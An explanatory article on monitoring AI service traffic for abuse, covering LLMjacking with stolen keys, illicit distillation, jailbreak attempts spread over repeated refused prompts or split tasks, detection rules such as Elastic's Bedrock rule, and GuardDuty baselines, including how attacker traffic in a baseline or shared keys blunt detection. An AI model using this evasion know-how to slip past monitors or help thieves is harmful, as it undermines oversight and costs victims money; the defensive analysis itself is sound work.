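# Anomaly detection on AI service traffic

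## Valid requests, hostile purposes: what the monitoring is for

Anomaly detection on AI service traffic is a security practice in which a company that sells or hosts AI models monitors incoming requests for unusual activity. Customers use these models over a network, sending requests (usually text) and receiving answers. The practice grew out of intrusion detection, a branch of computer security that began around 1980 and searches computer logs for break-ins and abuse. Operators of AI services have adopted it because some of the most damaging uses of a model involve ordinary, correctly written requests from accounts in good standing.

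### The ordinary checks

Take an invented accounting firm whose software sends invoices to a model and gets summaries back. Each request carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the firm's account. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another.)

A request must pass several checks before the model processes it. Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a reference page for programmers who use the company's Claude models, lists the error codes returned when a check fails. A malformed, revoked or expired key fails authentication, which establishes whose key it is, and produces error 401. A working key without permission for the resource it requests fails authorisation and produces 403. Bad formatting produces 400, and a message of more than 128 megabytes produces 413. Error 429 means the customer has hit a rate limit, a cap on how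 much it may send in a given time.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives misuse and capacity as the reasons for the caps, which are generous. The smallest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 allows 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. Monthly spending caps run from $500 to $200,000, and customers with custom contracts have none. There is also a "ramp limit", which is a little like anomaly detection but measures only volume. It compares a customer's token usage with that customer's own recent peak, so a firm whose usage jumps can get errors while still under its rate limit.

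Suppose a thief finds the firm's key and resells access to the model. Authentication succeeds because the key is genuine, authorisation succeeds because the firm has permission to call the model, and the thief's software formats its requests like everyone else's. The volume of requests may or may not reveal the theft. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) recounts a case investigated by Google in which someone using stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is a little over 1,000 calls a minute, about a quarter of Anthropic's smallest standard limit for Opus 5.5, so a cap on requests at that level would not have stopped the thief, though a cap on tokens or spending could well have. Whatever the volume, none of these checks establishes who is using the key or what they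 want the answers for.

### Metadata and content

An operator has to look for evidence of purpose in its records, which come in two kinds. The first is metadata, which is information about a request other than its text. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud business, shows a sample log entry for one call to a Claude model. The entry contains the user's name and account, the identifier of the access key, the time to the second, the network address, the client software and its version, the model and the type of credential, but not the prompt or the answer. Token counts are also metadata, and an operator can use them to distinguish a customer who sends long documents for short summaries from one who sends short questions and collects long answers.

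Content is the prompt, the answer and any tool calls (instructions a model gives to run a search, execute code or operate another program). AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that stores the full request and response next to the token counts.

Both of these logs belong to the customer, and both have gaps. Amazon leaves the content log off until the customer turns it on. For requests sent through the bedrock-mantle address, it also leaves the request-by-request metadata log off, and the content log doesn't cover those requests. A company whose key leaks may therefore have no record of what the thief asked. The operator is better placed because it must process all these fields to answer, but it can't always keep them. Anthropic's error page, for example, mentions customers with "zero data retention" arrangements. The Alan Turing Institute's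 *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* lists both privacy and data volume among the technique's limits, since query logs for a busy service can run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes).

One log entry rarely proves much. In a worked example on AWS's security blog, the final event is an ordinary call to a model. It is suspicious because the same role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) and the same network address had appeared an hour and a half earlier in a failed attempt to create a user named "adm1n".

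### Four threats

The thief's use of the accounting firm's key is an example of what security companies call LLMjacking, after "large language model", the type of AI behind chatbots. The cloud security firm Sysdig says it coined the word in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* Thieves use the access themselves or sell it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Of the threats that matter here, this one probably suits anomaly detection best, because the key's rightful owner has a history of use and the thief's habits are likely to differ from it.

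Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This training technique, called distillation, is routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes illicit distillation when the collector breaks the provider's terms. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this. A single question may not reveal the sender's purpose, because a request to repair some code reads the same whether the sender wants the code or training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many benign coding and defensive-security answers may learn skills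 that are also useful in cyberattacks.

Extraction requires no break-in either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a 2026 campaign (a set of requests that serve one attacker's purpose) whose operators manipulated exchanges with the model to try to obtain its protected reasoning, the internal working that it does not show to users. They broke no encryption and compromised no database.

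Repeated attempts to break a model's safeguards leave a different trace, a series of refusals. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, and people trying to get round this often fail many times first. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a position paper that proposes what to monitor, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks a company's travel assistant for a phishing email, supposedly for security testing, and keeps asking after several refusals. Since a single refusal shows only that the safeguard worked, they suggest looking for evidence of intent across the series by measuring how similar the refused prompts are.

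Finally, a user can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. They might ask for a web form, then a polite payment reminder, then a list of a bank's branches. Each is ordinary office work, but together they could be used for fraud. Zhang and colleagues describe a version within one conversation, in which a series of innocent-seeming prompts leads to a request the model would have refused at the outset. If the requests are spread across separate conversations, no single conversation contains anything objectionable.

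### Distance from normal, resemblance to known attacks

Monitoring systems can turn records like these into alarms in two basic ways. Anomaly detection flags activity that differs from a model of normal activity, while signature detection flags activity that matches a written description of a known attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) traces the distinction to a handful of works from the 1980s, including the intrusion-detection model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. Denning proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's normal behavior, called a baseline, and comparing new log entries with it.

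The accounting firm's baseline might show a few hundred invoices a day, on weekdays, from one city. A burst of programming questions on a Sunday night from another country would be an anomaly. A signature might flag any use of a key that someone has posted in a public code repository. That rule works on the firm's first day as a customer, whereas a baseline takes time to build. Neither alarm proves an attack, since the firm may have hired a programmer abroad who posted the key by mistake.

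In Axelsson's account, anomaly detection "promises" to catch new attacks and abuses of legitimate access that are hard to define in a policy. But it tends to consume computing resources, and an attacker might train it to accept illegitimate activity as normal. Signature detection is fast and efficient against known attacks but has difficulty with unknown ones, and someone has to keep its list of signatures up to date. The two methods have complementary weaknesses, and researchers were already proposing to combine them in 1988. Axelsson's word "promises" is apt, because a method that could in principle detect new attacks may still miss most of them in practice or bury them in false alarms.

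A content classifier, by contrast, is a model that judges whether a single prompt or conversation is harmful, regardless of what is normal for the sender. If the accounting firm's key sends a request to explain a Python loop, a classifier would not flag it, but a monitor with a baseline might well do so. For a security company that analyses malware, a classifier may flag prompts that a monitor would not, because they are ordinary for that customer. OpenAI lists classifiers and investigations into coordinated attempts as separate parts of its defence against illicit distillation.

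Descriptions of monitoring products often blur the two kinds of detection. A system that flags "behaviour resembling known attack precursors" measures resemblance to known attacks, whereas anomaly detection measures distance from normal. An attack precursor is an observable step that tends to come before an attack and may be harmless in itself, such as testing whether a key works. The difference is easiest to see with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. One can measure how far a new prompt lies from everyday prompts, or how near it lies to a cluster of known hostile ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend both and list them as separate signals.

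A request can be close to known attacks, close to the customer's normal traffic, both, or neither. The security company's malware questions are close to both. The accounting firm's request for a poem in Icelandic is close to neither, and a new kind of attack may well be close to neither too. Neither measurement separates such an attack from the poem, which is a large part of why novel attacks are hard to catch without also flagging many innocent people.

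Official guidance also mixes the two ideas. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the warning signs in the agencies' advisory on distillation. An operator can define some of these in advance and apply them to any account, such as round-the-clock use without idle periods or a new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum. Sudden changes in identifying metadata mean something only against an account's own past. The agencies also recommend watching for "deviations from legitimate usage patterns", which is anomaly detection. The Turing Institute's description likewise puts adversarial probing patterns next to deviation from intended use. Using both approaches is sensible, but if someone reports a single success figure for the mixture, readers can't tell whether the system would detect an attack that no one has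 described in advance.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An anomaly detector usually gives activity an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from the baseline. The operator picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. Judging the result requires cases whose true nature is known. The invented counts below cover 10,000 cases, each of which is one account's traffic over one day.

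| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 per cent. Precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate, is the share of alarms that point to a real attack, here 80 out of 278, or about 29 per cent. So although the detector wrongly flags only 2 per cent of harmless cases, staff investigate innocent customers in about seven alarms out of ten. If attacks are rarer than the one case in a hundred assumed here, precision is lower still.

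Changing the threshold improves some of these figures and worsens others. Suppose the operator raises it, so that the detector flags only 60 attacks and 50 harmless cases. The false-positive rate drops to about 0.5 per cent and precision rises to 55 per cent, but the detector now misses 40 attacks instead of 20. A detection rate means little on its own, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 per cent.

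The unit of counting matters as much. A case can be a request, an account-day or a window, which is a batch of requests judged together. If the unit is the request, even a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent means that a harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests a day will set off an alarm about once a day.

Published figures do not always meet this standard. The Turing Institute states on its page that false-positive rates are "often 20-40% in anomaly detection", but it gives no source and does not say what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of harmless cases, the detector would flag at least one harmless case in five and be close to useless on a large service. If it is a share of alarms, precision would be 60 to 80 per cent, more than double the figure in the table.

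## Attack precursors: known preparatory steps written as rules

Before a thief can make use of the accounting firm's stolen key, they have to find out whether it still works, which models it gives access to and what its spending limit is. Each check leaves an entry in a log. The firm's own programmers occasionally make the same checks, so a single entry is only weak evidence of theft. But a customer or operator who knows what thieves tend to do first can write a rule that raises an alarm when it happens.

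### What counts as a precursor

An attack precursor is a step that leaves a trace in the records, comes before the main harm, and occurs more often in the lead-up to an attack than in harmless use. Listing the models that a stolen key can reach is a precursor, but sending 200,000 requests with it is the attack itself, because by then the owner is paying. The request for a poem in Icelandic was rare, but it was not a precursor, because thieves are presumably no more likely than other users to make one.

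The value of a precursor as evidence depends on how often attackers take the step and how often harmless users do. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of attacks that include the step ÷ share of harmless cases that include it

Multiplying the initial odds of an attack by the ratio gives the odds once the step has been seen. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 account-days were attacks, so the initial odds are 1 to 99. The table adds four steps to that example, again with invented figures.

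| Step | Share of attacks | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio | Attacks among flagged cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Using a valid key | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| Asking for something in Icelandic | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Calling from a new network address | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4% |
| Listing the models, then calling one | 60% | 1% | 60 | 38% |

Using a valid key is universal, while asking for Icelandic is rare, but both have a ratio of 1, so neither helps distinguish attacks from harmless use. A rule on new addresses would catch 80 attacks, compared with 60 for a rule on listing and calling, but it would also flag 1,980 harmless account-days instead of 99. The listing rule raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 60:99, which gives the 38 per cent figure.

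Ratios for different steps can be multiplied if the steps are independent, meaning that among thieves, and separately among harmless users, taking one step doesn't make the other more likely. A new address followed by listing and calling would then give 4 × 60 = 240, and about 71 per cent of the cases with both would be attacks. The real figure may well be lower, because these steps probably aren't independent: a programmer trying the service for the first time from home does both at once.

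### A rule for Amazon Bedrock

In June, Elastic, a company whose software searches and monitors logs, released one such rule, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026). Bedrock is the Amazon service through which customers call models from Anthropic, Amazon and others. "Enumeration" means listing the models, and "invocation" means calling them.

The rule searches CloudTrail, Amazon's metadata log, for a successful request to list the available models, followed within 15 minutes by a successful call to a model made with the same key. The key's identifier must begin with AKIA, which marks a long-term key that belongs to a named user and works until someone revokes it. Any of Bedrock's four commands for calling a model counts. The rule does not depend on the prompt's content, which model the caller chose or how many calls followed.

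Neither event alone is much evidence of an attack, since Bedrock exists for calling models and a programmer may list them to check whether a new one has arrived. Seeing both within 15 minutes is more suspicious, because somebody who lists the models and immediately tries one is probably new to the account. A program that has been summarising invoices for months already has its model's name in its settings. A long-lived key adds to the suspicion because, according to Elastic, legitimate programs in production almost always run under roles, which use short-lived credentials.

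The rule detects first-time Bedrock users with long-term keys, and Elastic notes that some of them are honest developers. It advises staff to confirm that the person is a known engineer with a legitimate purpose, and its investigation guide adds checks on the network address, the client software and whether a burst of calls followed. Elastic also suggests moving all Bedrock work to roles, which is good security practice and also improves the rule. Once no honest user has a reason to use Bedrock with a long-term key, the harmless share falls towards zero and the likelihood ratio rises. At a start-up where every engineer has such a key, an alert from the same rule would be much weaker evidence. Elastic gives no figure for either share, so the 60 and 1 per cent in the table remain guesses.

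Each alert carries the severity "high" and a risk score of 73. The score is a constant written into the rule, so it is the same whether a thief or a new engineer triggers the alert. It is neither a 73 per cent chance of an attack nor an anomaly score. It may help a busy team decide which of many alerts to open first.

The alert also comes a little late, because the rule runs every ten minutes and can't match until a model call has succeeded. A thief may therefore have been active for ten minutes before anyone is alerted. In Google's million-dollar case, charges mounted at roughly $2,000 a minute, so ten minutes would cost about $20,000, far less than the full bill. Rules on earlier steps would give more time, but those steps also tend to have more innocent explanations.

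### LLMjacking from 2024 to 2026

The rule is meant to detect LLMjacking, which Sysdig first described. Brucato (2024) reported in *LLMjacking* that attackers had stolen cloud credentials from a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. Their script could test credentials against ten AI services. They also appeared to be using a reverse proxy, a relay that lets many people use a pool of accounts without seeing the keys, which suggested that they planned to sell access.

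Brucato's estimate of the damage, more than $46,000 a day, was a calculated maximum. Claude 2 cost an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, so a thief who used the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute would run up charges of $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Brucato assumed the thief did this in four of Amazon's regions at once.

The trade in stolen LLM access grew quickly. CyberInsider reports that Sysdig saw a tenfold rise in requests by July 2024, most of them for role-playing conversations. Techzine reports that decoy servers set up by security researchers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes the business behind those sessions, including a marketplace that sold the stolen access through Telegram and Discord.

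By November 2026 actual bills had exceeded Brucato's ceiling. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google's finding that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that some groups break into companies and others resell the access. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, says in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) that Google saw only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now sees an ecosystem.

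All of these figures come from incidents that security companies investigated or attracted with decoys, and most of those companies sell protection. The figures are good evidence of what one theft can cost, but they don't show what share of the keys in use on a given day are held by thieves, which is the starting point for the odds calculation.

### Warning signs in the log

In the fastest published case, the attacker took several steps before sending the requests that ran up the bill. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports that the campaign sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, almost a hundred times the rate in Google's case. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes the sequence. The attacker had a long-term key, checked what the account was and tested its permissions. The account had no access to the models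 at first, so the attacker obtained temporary credentials with wider permissions and completed the steps needed to open the models before starting the burst.

 Those steps exist because, as Brucato explains, cloud providers leave the models switched off until a customer requests them, although approval usually comes quickly.

Switching on a model is one of the better warning signs. Google's investigators found several victims whose AI services had been off until intruders enabled them, and the investigators advise companies to start by watching for such changes. The likelihood ratio should be very high at a company that doesn't use AI, where almost nobody has a legitimate reason to enable a model, and much lower at one that adopts a new model every month.

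Brucato's report also describes a weaker sign. The attackers sent Bedrock a deliberately invalid request to check whether a key could access the models. A key without access would have produced an "access denied" error, so an error about the request's format showed that the key worked. Sysdig's rule flags any model call that ends in that format error. But a programmer who mistypes a request produces the same log entry, and that probably happens daily in a busy development team.

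The attackers also checked whether the account was recording prompts and answers, which an auditor might occasionally do too. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* adds requests for a higher quota. Thieves sometimes make these requests so they can send more calls per minute, and growing customers make them for the same reason. The page also mentions GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, which looks for anomalous behaviour instead of a fixed step.

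### Refused prompts that keep coming back

These signs are all metadata, but content can supply precursors too. The clearest candidate is a run of similar refused prompts, which Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for. A monitor would store each refused prompt as an embedding, compare each new one with those already stored, and raise an alarm when enough of them lie close together. The refusals come before the harm because the attacker has not yet obtained anything.

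Honest people also rephrase refused questions. If the accounting firm asks for a stern letter to a debtor and the model refuses because the draft sounds like a threat, the bookkeeper will probably soften the wording and try again, perhaps twice. Two or three similar refusals must be common among harmless users, particularly if the model refuses too readily, but forty in an hour are hard to explain as honest rephrasing. The likelihood ratio depends on how many refusals the operator's rule requires, and it changes whenever a new model refuses more or less often than the old one.

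Zhang and colleagues propose this signal without testing it, and they give no count or similarity threshold. They acknowledge that a legitimate but complicated instruction can look just like a malicious one. They also suggest watching, alongside the refusals, for a rapid change in a session's purpose, such as a move from general questions to requests for sensitive data. Because analysing text with a language model takes time, they would run fast fixed rules on everything and save the slower analysis for risky or ambiguous cases.

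### A shared catalogue of steps

Security teams need common names for these steps to compare rules or spot gaps between them. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue for this purpose called *ATLAS* (2026), short for "Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems". It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

ATLAS sorts attacker behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The 16 tactics run from reconnaissance, where the attacker gathers information, to impact, where the damage occurs (insidejob, *MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). Most have counterparts in ordinary hacking. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* identifies two as specific to AI. AI Model Access concerns how much of a model the attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations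 such as training a substitute model to practise on.

The theft of the accounting firm's key would fit this scheme fairly well. Using the key falls under initial access, where Vectra AI's *How MITRE ATLAS Helps Detect LLM Attacks in Cloud AI* lists the Valid Accounts technique. Reaching the model falls under AI Model Access, and running up the bill falls under impact. The catalogue also records real incidents this way. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking*, a copy of the entry on Sysdig's 2024 case, divides the incident into seven steps and six techniques. Elastic labels its rule with ATT&CK names, putting listing models under discovery and using the stolen key under initial access.

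The order is only a guide, since attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones, as the attackers CrowdStrike described did after finding the models closed. A step in the catalogue isn't necessarily good evidence of an attack. Using a valid account is one such step, but every paying customer does it too. Similarly, CrowdStrike found that AI Model Access made up 16 per cent of the ATLAS techniques it observed, but this figure covers only the mix of techniques among attackers, not how often harmless users do the same things.

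New attacks enter ATLAS only after someone has noticed and described them. The catalogue grew from 84 techniques in February 2026 to about 101 in the May release. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, says one of its projects contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

A rule, too, can only flag a step that someone has already described, however good its likelihood ratio. Sysdig published its rule together with its description of LLMjacking, so the delay between the two can be very short, but the thieves were already at work by then. Morin notes that they have since gone from using models that the victim had already enabled to enabling new ones, a step that a rule written for the earlier habit would not match.

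## Baselines for each identity: what is normal for this key or account

Elastic's rule applies the same test to every customer, but listing models is routine for some users and unheard of for others. According to Sumo Logic, which sells log-monitoring software, browsing the models in Amazon's web console is enough to produce the log entry, so an alarm on every occurrence would give its customers' analysts too many alerts. Sumo Logic instead records who lists models during a set period, then raises an alarm the first time a user outside that record lists them. This very small baseline covers a single action, but it separates a programmer who browses models every week from an invoice program that has never done so.

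An identity is anything with its own profile, whether a key, a user, a role or a whole organisation. Separate profiles are useful because averages hide large differences between identities. In the earlier table, a new network address appeared in 80 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of harmless account-days, a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose that the accounting firm's program runs on one server and calls from a new address on only 0.5 per cent of harmless days, and that a consultancy whose staff travel does so on 60 per cent. For the firm, the ratio is 160, and a new address raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 160:99, a probability of about 62 per cent. For the consultancy, the ratio is 1.3, so a new address is almost no evidence of an attack.

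### GuardDuty AI Protection

Amazon sells this sort of profiling as AI Protection, an optional plan in its GuardDuty service that launched on 14 July 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS retools Security Hub for AI and multicloud threats* (2026) describes the plan as generally available, and Amazon's launch notice, which IAMTrail's *GuardDuty Announcements* reproduces, doesn't mention a preview. Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026), a Japanese cloud company's hands-on test from launch day, calls it a preview because the console still labelled it as one. A companion feature that uses AI to investigate alerts was in preview at the time, which may have added to the confusion.

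Once a customer switches the plan on, GuardDuty starts its own feed of CloudTrail events from Bedrock and from SageMaker, another Amazon service for running models. The customer doesn't have to turn on any logs and can't change the feed's settings, according to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*. The feed also appears to cover calls through the bedrock-mantle address, which Amazon's ordinary request log leaves out by default. A machine-learning model uses these events to build a baseline for each user or role and one for the whole account.

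AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists the features in the profile:

- the calling interface, meaning which of several commands the program used to reach the model
- the model
- the network address and the organisation that owns the network
- the client software

GuardDuty also tracks the average number of input and output tokens. All of this is metadata, so the profile can show that the accounting firm's key has started calling a new model from another country, but not that its questions have shifted from invoices to role-play.

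Two kinds of alert, which AWS calls findings, depend on the baseline. AnomalousModelInvocation fires when a call departs significantly from the profile, for instance because it comes from an address or client program that GuardDuty has not seen before. CostHarvesting concerns token volumes, and it needs more. GuardDuty must also connect the unusual volume with "other unusual signals" before it raises the alert. AWS doesn't name those signals or explain the requirement, but the reason is probably that token counts jump for innocent reasons all the time. The firm's bookkeeper might paste in a 200-page contract. (A third finding, for prompts that try to override a model's instructions, relies on a content filter and has no baseline.)

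A sample alert in Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026), a second test by the same company, lists the user, model, address and country, along with three reasons for suspicion: neither the user nor the account had previously used that network owner, command or model. This is more helpful than a score alone because staff can check whether the firm has just changed internet provider.

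Both findings have a default severity of "Low", whereas Elastic labels its rule "high". Classmethod's sample of the token-volume finding was marked "Medium", but the anomaly finding that its tester triggered was Low. Low seems right for a single departure from habit, since most are presumably innocent. But a team that responds only to high-severity alerts may not look at the finding until the bill arrives.

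### Scoring a never-seen network

AWS does not publish the formula that turns these features into a decision. A standard measure from information theory, called surprise, shows how one might work. The monitor uses the identity's past calls to estimate the probability *p* of what has just happened, and then calculates:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the event was half as likely. The table applies the formula to an invented record of 10,000 past calls by the accounting firm.

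| Network of the new call | Past calls from it | Estimated probability | Surprise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main office | 9,000 | 90% | 0.2 bits |
| Bookkeeper's home | 900 | 9% | 3.5 bits |
| Branch office | 100 | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| Never seen | 0 | 0.01% | 13.3 bits |

If the monitor counted only past calls, a new network would have a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise. So the monitor includes the new call in the count, which makes the probability 1 in 10,001. That is about 13 bits, roughly as surprising as thirteen heads in a row from a fair coin. With a threshold of 10 bits, only the last row would raise an alarm.

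Even 13 bits is probably too many, because 10,000 calls are not 10,000 separate chances for a new network to appear. A program on one server makes all its calls from the same place. If the calls cover 30 working days and the firm's network changes only from one day to the next, a better estimate is one new network in 31 days, which is about 5 bits.

Adding up several features can inflate the score much more. Say the bookkeeper gets a new laptop, with a newer client program and a built-in mobile connection. The network is new (13.3 bits) and so is the client (another 13.3). The total of 26.6 bits corresponds to an event with a probability of one in 100 million, although all that happened was that someone bought a laptop. Adding surprises is valid only when the features are independent, which is the same condition that applies to multiplying likelihood ratios. The correct sum is:

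surprise(network) + surprise(client, given the network)

If half of all new networks appear with a new client, the new client adds only 1 bit. The total is then 14.3 bits, or about one in 20,000, so the simple sum made the event look 5,000 times rarer than it was.

One customer's history rarely contains enough new networks to estimate that "half", so a monitor has to learn it from many customers or from a model of how features occur together. Amazon took the second approach in a 2021 GuardDuty detector that covers activity across a customer's whole cloud account. According to AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity*, the detector uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns which combinations of features are probable by compressing records into a few numbers and rebuilding them. A user can therefore do something for the first time without raising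 an alarm if it fits the rest of their work. AWS doesn't say whether AI Protection uses the same kind of network.

The laptop problem also affects the second signal that CostHarvesting requires. If the firm installs a new program that sends longer prompts, the token volume and the client software both change for that reason, so the second signal adds little evidence of theft. A high score alone isn't evidence of theft either, since the poem in Icelandic would also get one.

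### Customers without a settled normal

These baselines require the identity to have a history. GuardDuty doesn't analyze activity from before the customer switched it on, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs*, and Classmethod says a baseline takes 7 to 14 days to form. Some products have a grace period. Skyhigh Security's product for monitoring cloud service use needs 30 days of activity from each new user before it reports anomalies for that user, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies*. This spares new customers many false alarms, but a theft could be over before the grace period ends, since the million-dollar theft that Google investigated took less than eight hours.

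GuardDuty may report anomalies while it is still building a baseline. In Classmethod's first test, an engineer enabled AI Protection, sent a mock attack and several other prompts, and about ten minutes later received an AnomalousModelInvocation finding as well as the expected one for the mock attack. The recorded causes of the anomaly were token volume and previously unseen features. Perhaps all activity counts as new when the profile is almost empty. The anomaly finding was a false alarm for a stolen key, since the engineer was using the company's own account.

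A monitor can also borrow a baseline from similar customers, known as a peer group. One simple way to mix the two is:

*p* = (*c* + *m* × *q*) ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of calls the customer has made, *c* is how many of them went to a particular model, *q* is the share of the peer group's calls that go to that model, and *m* is the weight given to the peer group, measured in calls. Suppose *q* is 5 per cent and *m* is 100. On a new customer's first day the estimate is 5 per cent, so a call to that model carries 4.3 bits of surprise. After 10,000 calls to other models, the estimate depends mostly on the customer's own history, and the same call carries 11 bits. GuardDuty's account-wide baseline probably does something similar on a small scale by comparing a new employee's calls with those of colleagues. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the peers, and a bad choice makes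 honest but unusual customers look suspicious. For example, an accounting firm in Reykjavík would look odd on its first day if all the other accounting firms were in Ohio.

An account's history can also become out of date. When the accounting firm launches a chatbot for its clients, its account may start calling a new model through a new command, from a new server, with twenty times the usual tokens. In the metadata, this looks much like LLMjacking, and requiring a second signal doesn't help because the signals all change together.

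The usual remedy is to discard old data, so that the chatbot's traffic soon becomes part of the baseline. CloudWatch, Amazon's general monitoring service, learns hourly, daily and weekly patterns from at most two weeks of data, according to an answer in the support thread *cloudwatch alarm with sum over 1 day never stops training*. Skyhigh Security refreshes its thresholds every two months. But with only two weeks of data, work on the firm's year-end accounts would look new every year, and an undetected thief's traffic would become part of the baseline as quickly as the chatbot's. The 2021 GuardDuty detector evidently uses a longer history, because AWS says it distinguishes things a user does a few times a month from things they do less than once a month.

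The firm could also write a suppression rule, which hides findings that match certain conditions. Since April 2026, these rules can refer to any field in a finding, according to AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty*. A rule that hides alerts about the chatbot's model would stop the unwanted alerts on launch day, but as long as it stayed in place, it would also hide alerts about a thief using that model.

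### Agents and shared keys

An AI agent, a program in which a model chooses its own next steps, may never have a stable baseline, because it might repair code one day and read contracts the next. If an ordinary program averages 2,000 input tokens per call with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 200, a call with 10,000 tokens is 40 standard deviations above average and would stand out. If an agent averages 20,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 30,000, even a call with 100,000 tokens is less than three standard deviations above average, so almost no call would look unusual.

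Features that depend on the machine may still be informative, since an agent that changes task every day can keep calling from the same server. Narrower identities help too. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that Amazon has announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. A company could then profile the agent that reads contracts separately from the one that repairs code. However, a sub-agent that exists for ten minutes has no history, like a new customer, so the monitor has to compare it with other agents of the same type.

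A reseller's key has the opposite problem, with too many people sharing one identity. If 5,000 users each send 20 requests a day, the key carries 100,000 requests. When one user starts sending 1,000, the total rises by about 1 per cent, which is probably less than the normal variation between weekdays. The other features don't help either, because every call comes from the reseller's servers and client software. An AnomalousModelInvocation alert might show that someone had stolen the reseller's key, but it would show little about what any of the 5,000 users was doing.

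The remedy is to attach a user's identity to each request and keep a baseline for each user. AWS has a feature, trusted identity propagation, that does this for the people and programs behind a shared role. A reseller would have to do something similar for its customers, most of whom have no relationship with the model's operator. That takes engineering work and gives the operator more personal data, and the operator has to rely on the reseller to identify users correctly.

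### An attacker in the baseline

In each of these cases the monitor learns from honest use, but a baseline can also include attack traffic. If a thief is already using the firm's key when the customer turns on GuardDuty, the first two weeks of the baseline will include the thief's calls. If 500 of the 10,000 calls in the earlier example had come from the thief's network, another call from there would carry 4.3 bits of surprise instead of 13.3, well below the 10-bit threshold. The damage to detection depends largely on how much of the baseline is attack traffic.

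Forgetting old data doesn't help while the thief is still active. The firm can replace its keys before the learning period begins, which locks the thief out but also stops every program that uses an old key until someone updates it. If the firm discovers the theft later, it can disable GuardDuty. According to the AWS FAQs, this deletes the remaining data and resets the service, presumably including the contaminated profile. The firm would then lose its past findings and have to repeat the learning period. Fixed rules can still catch some misuse because they don't depend on the account's past behavior. For example, GuardDuty's basic plan can flag someone turning off the log of prompts and answers.

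In illicit distillation, the attacker is often the account holder. If they have used the account to collect training data since its first day, that activity is part of the account's baseline. To detect the distillation, an operator has to compare the account with other customers' accounts or look at several accounts together.

### Published performance figures

AWS's documentation for AI Protection gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021) states that the 2021 detector cut alerts about suspicious user behaviour by more than 50 per cent "compared to anomaly detection alone".

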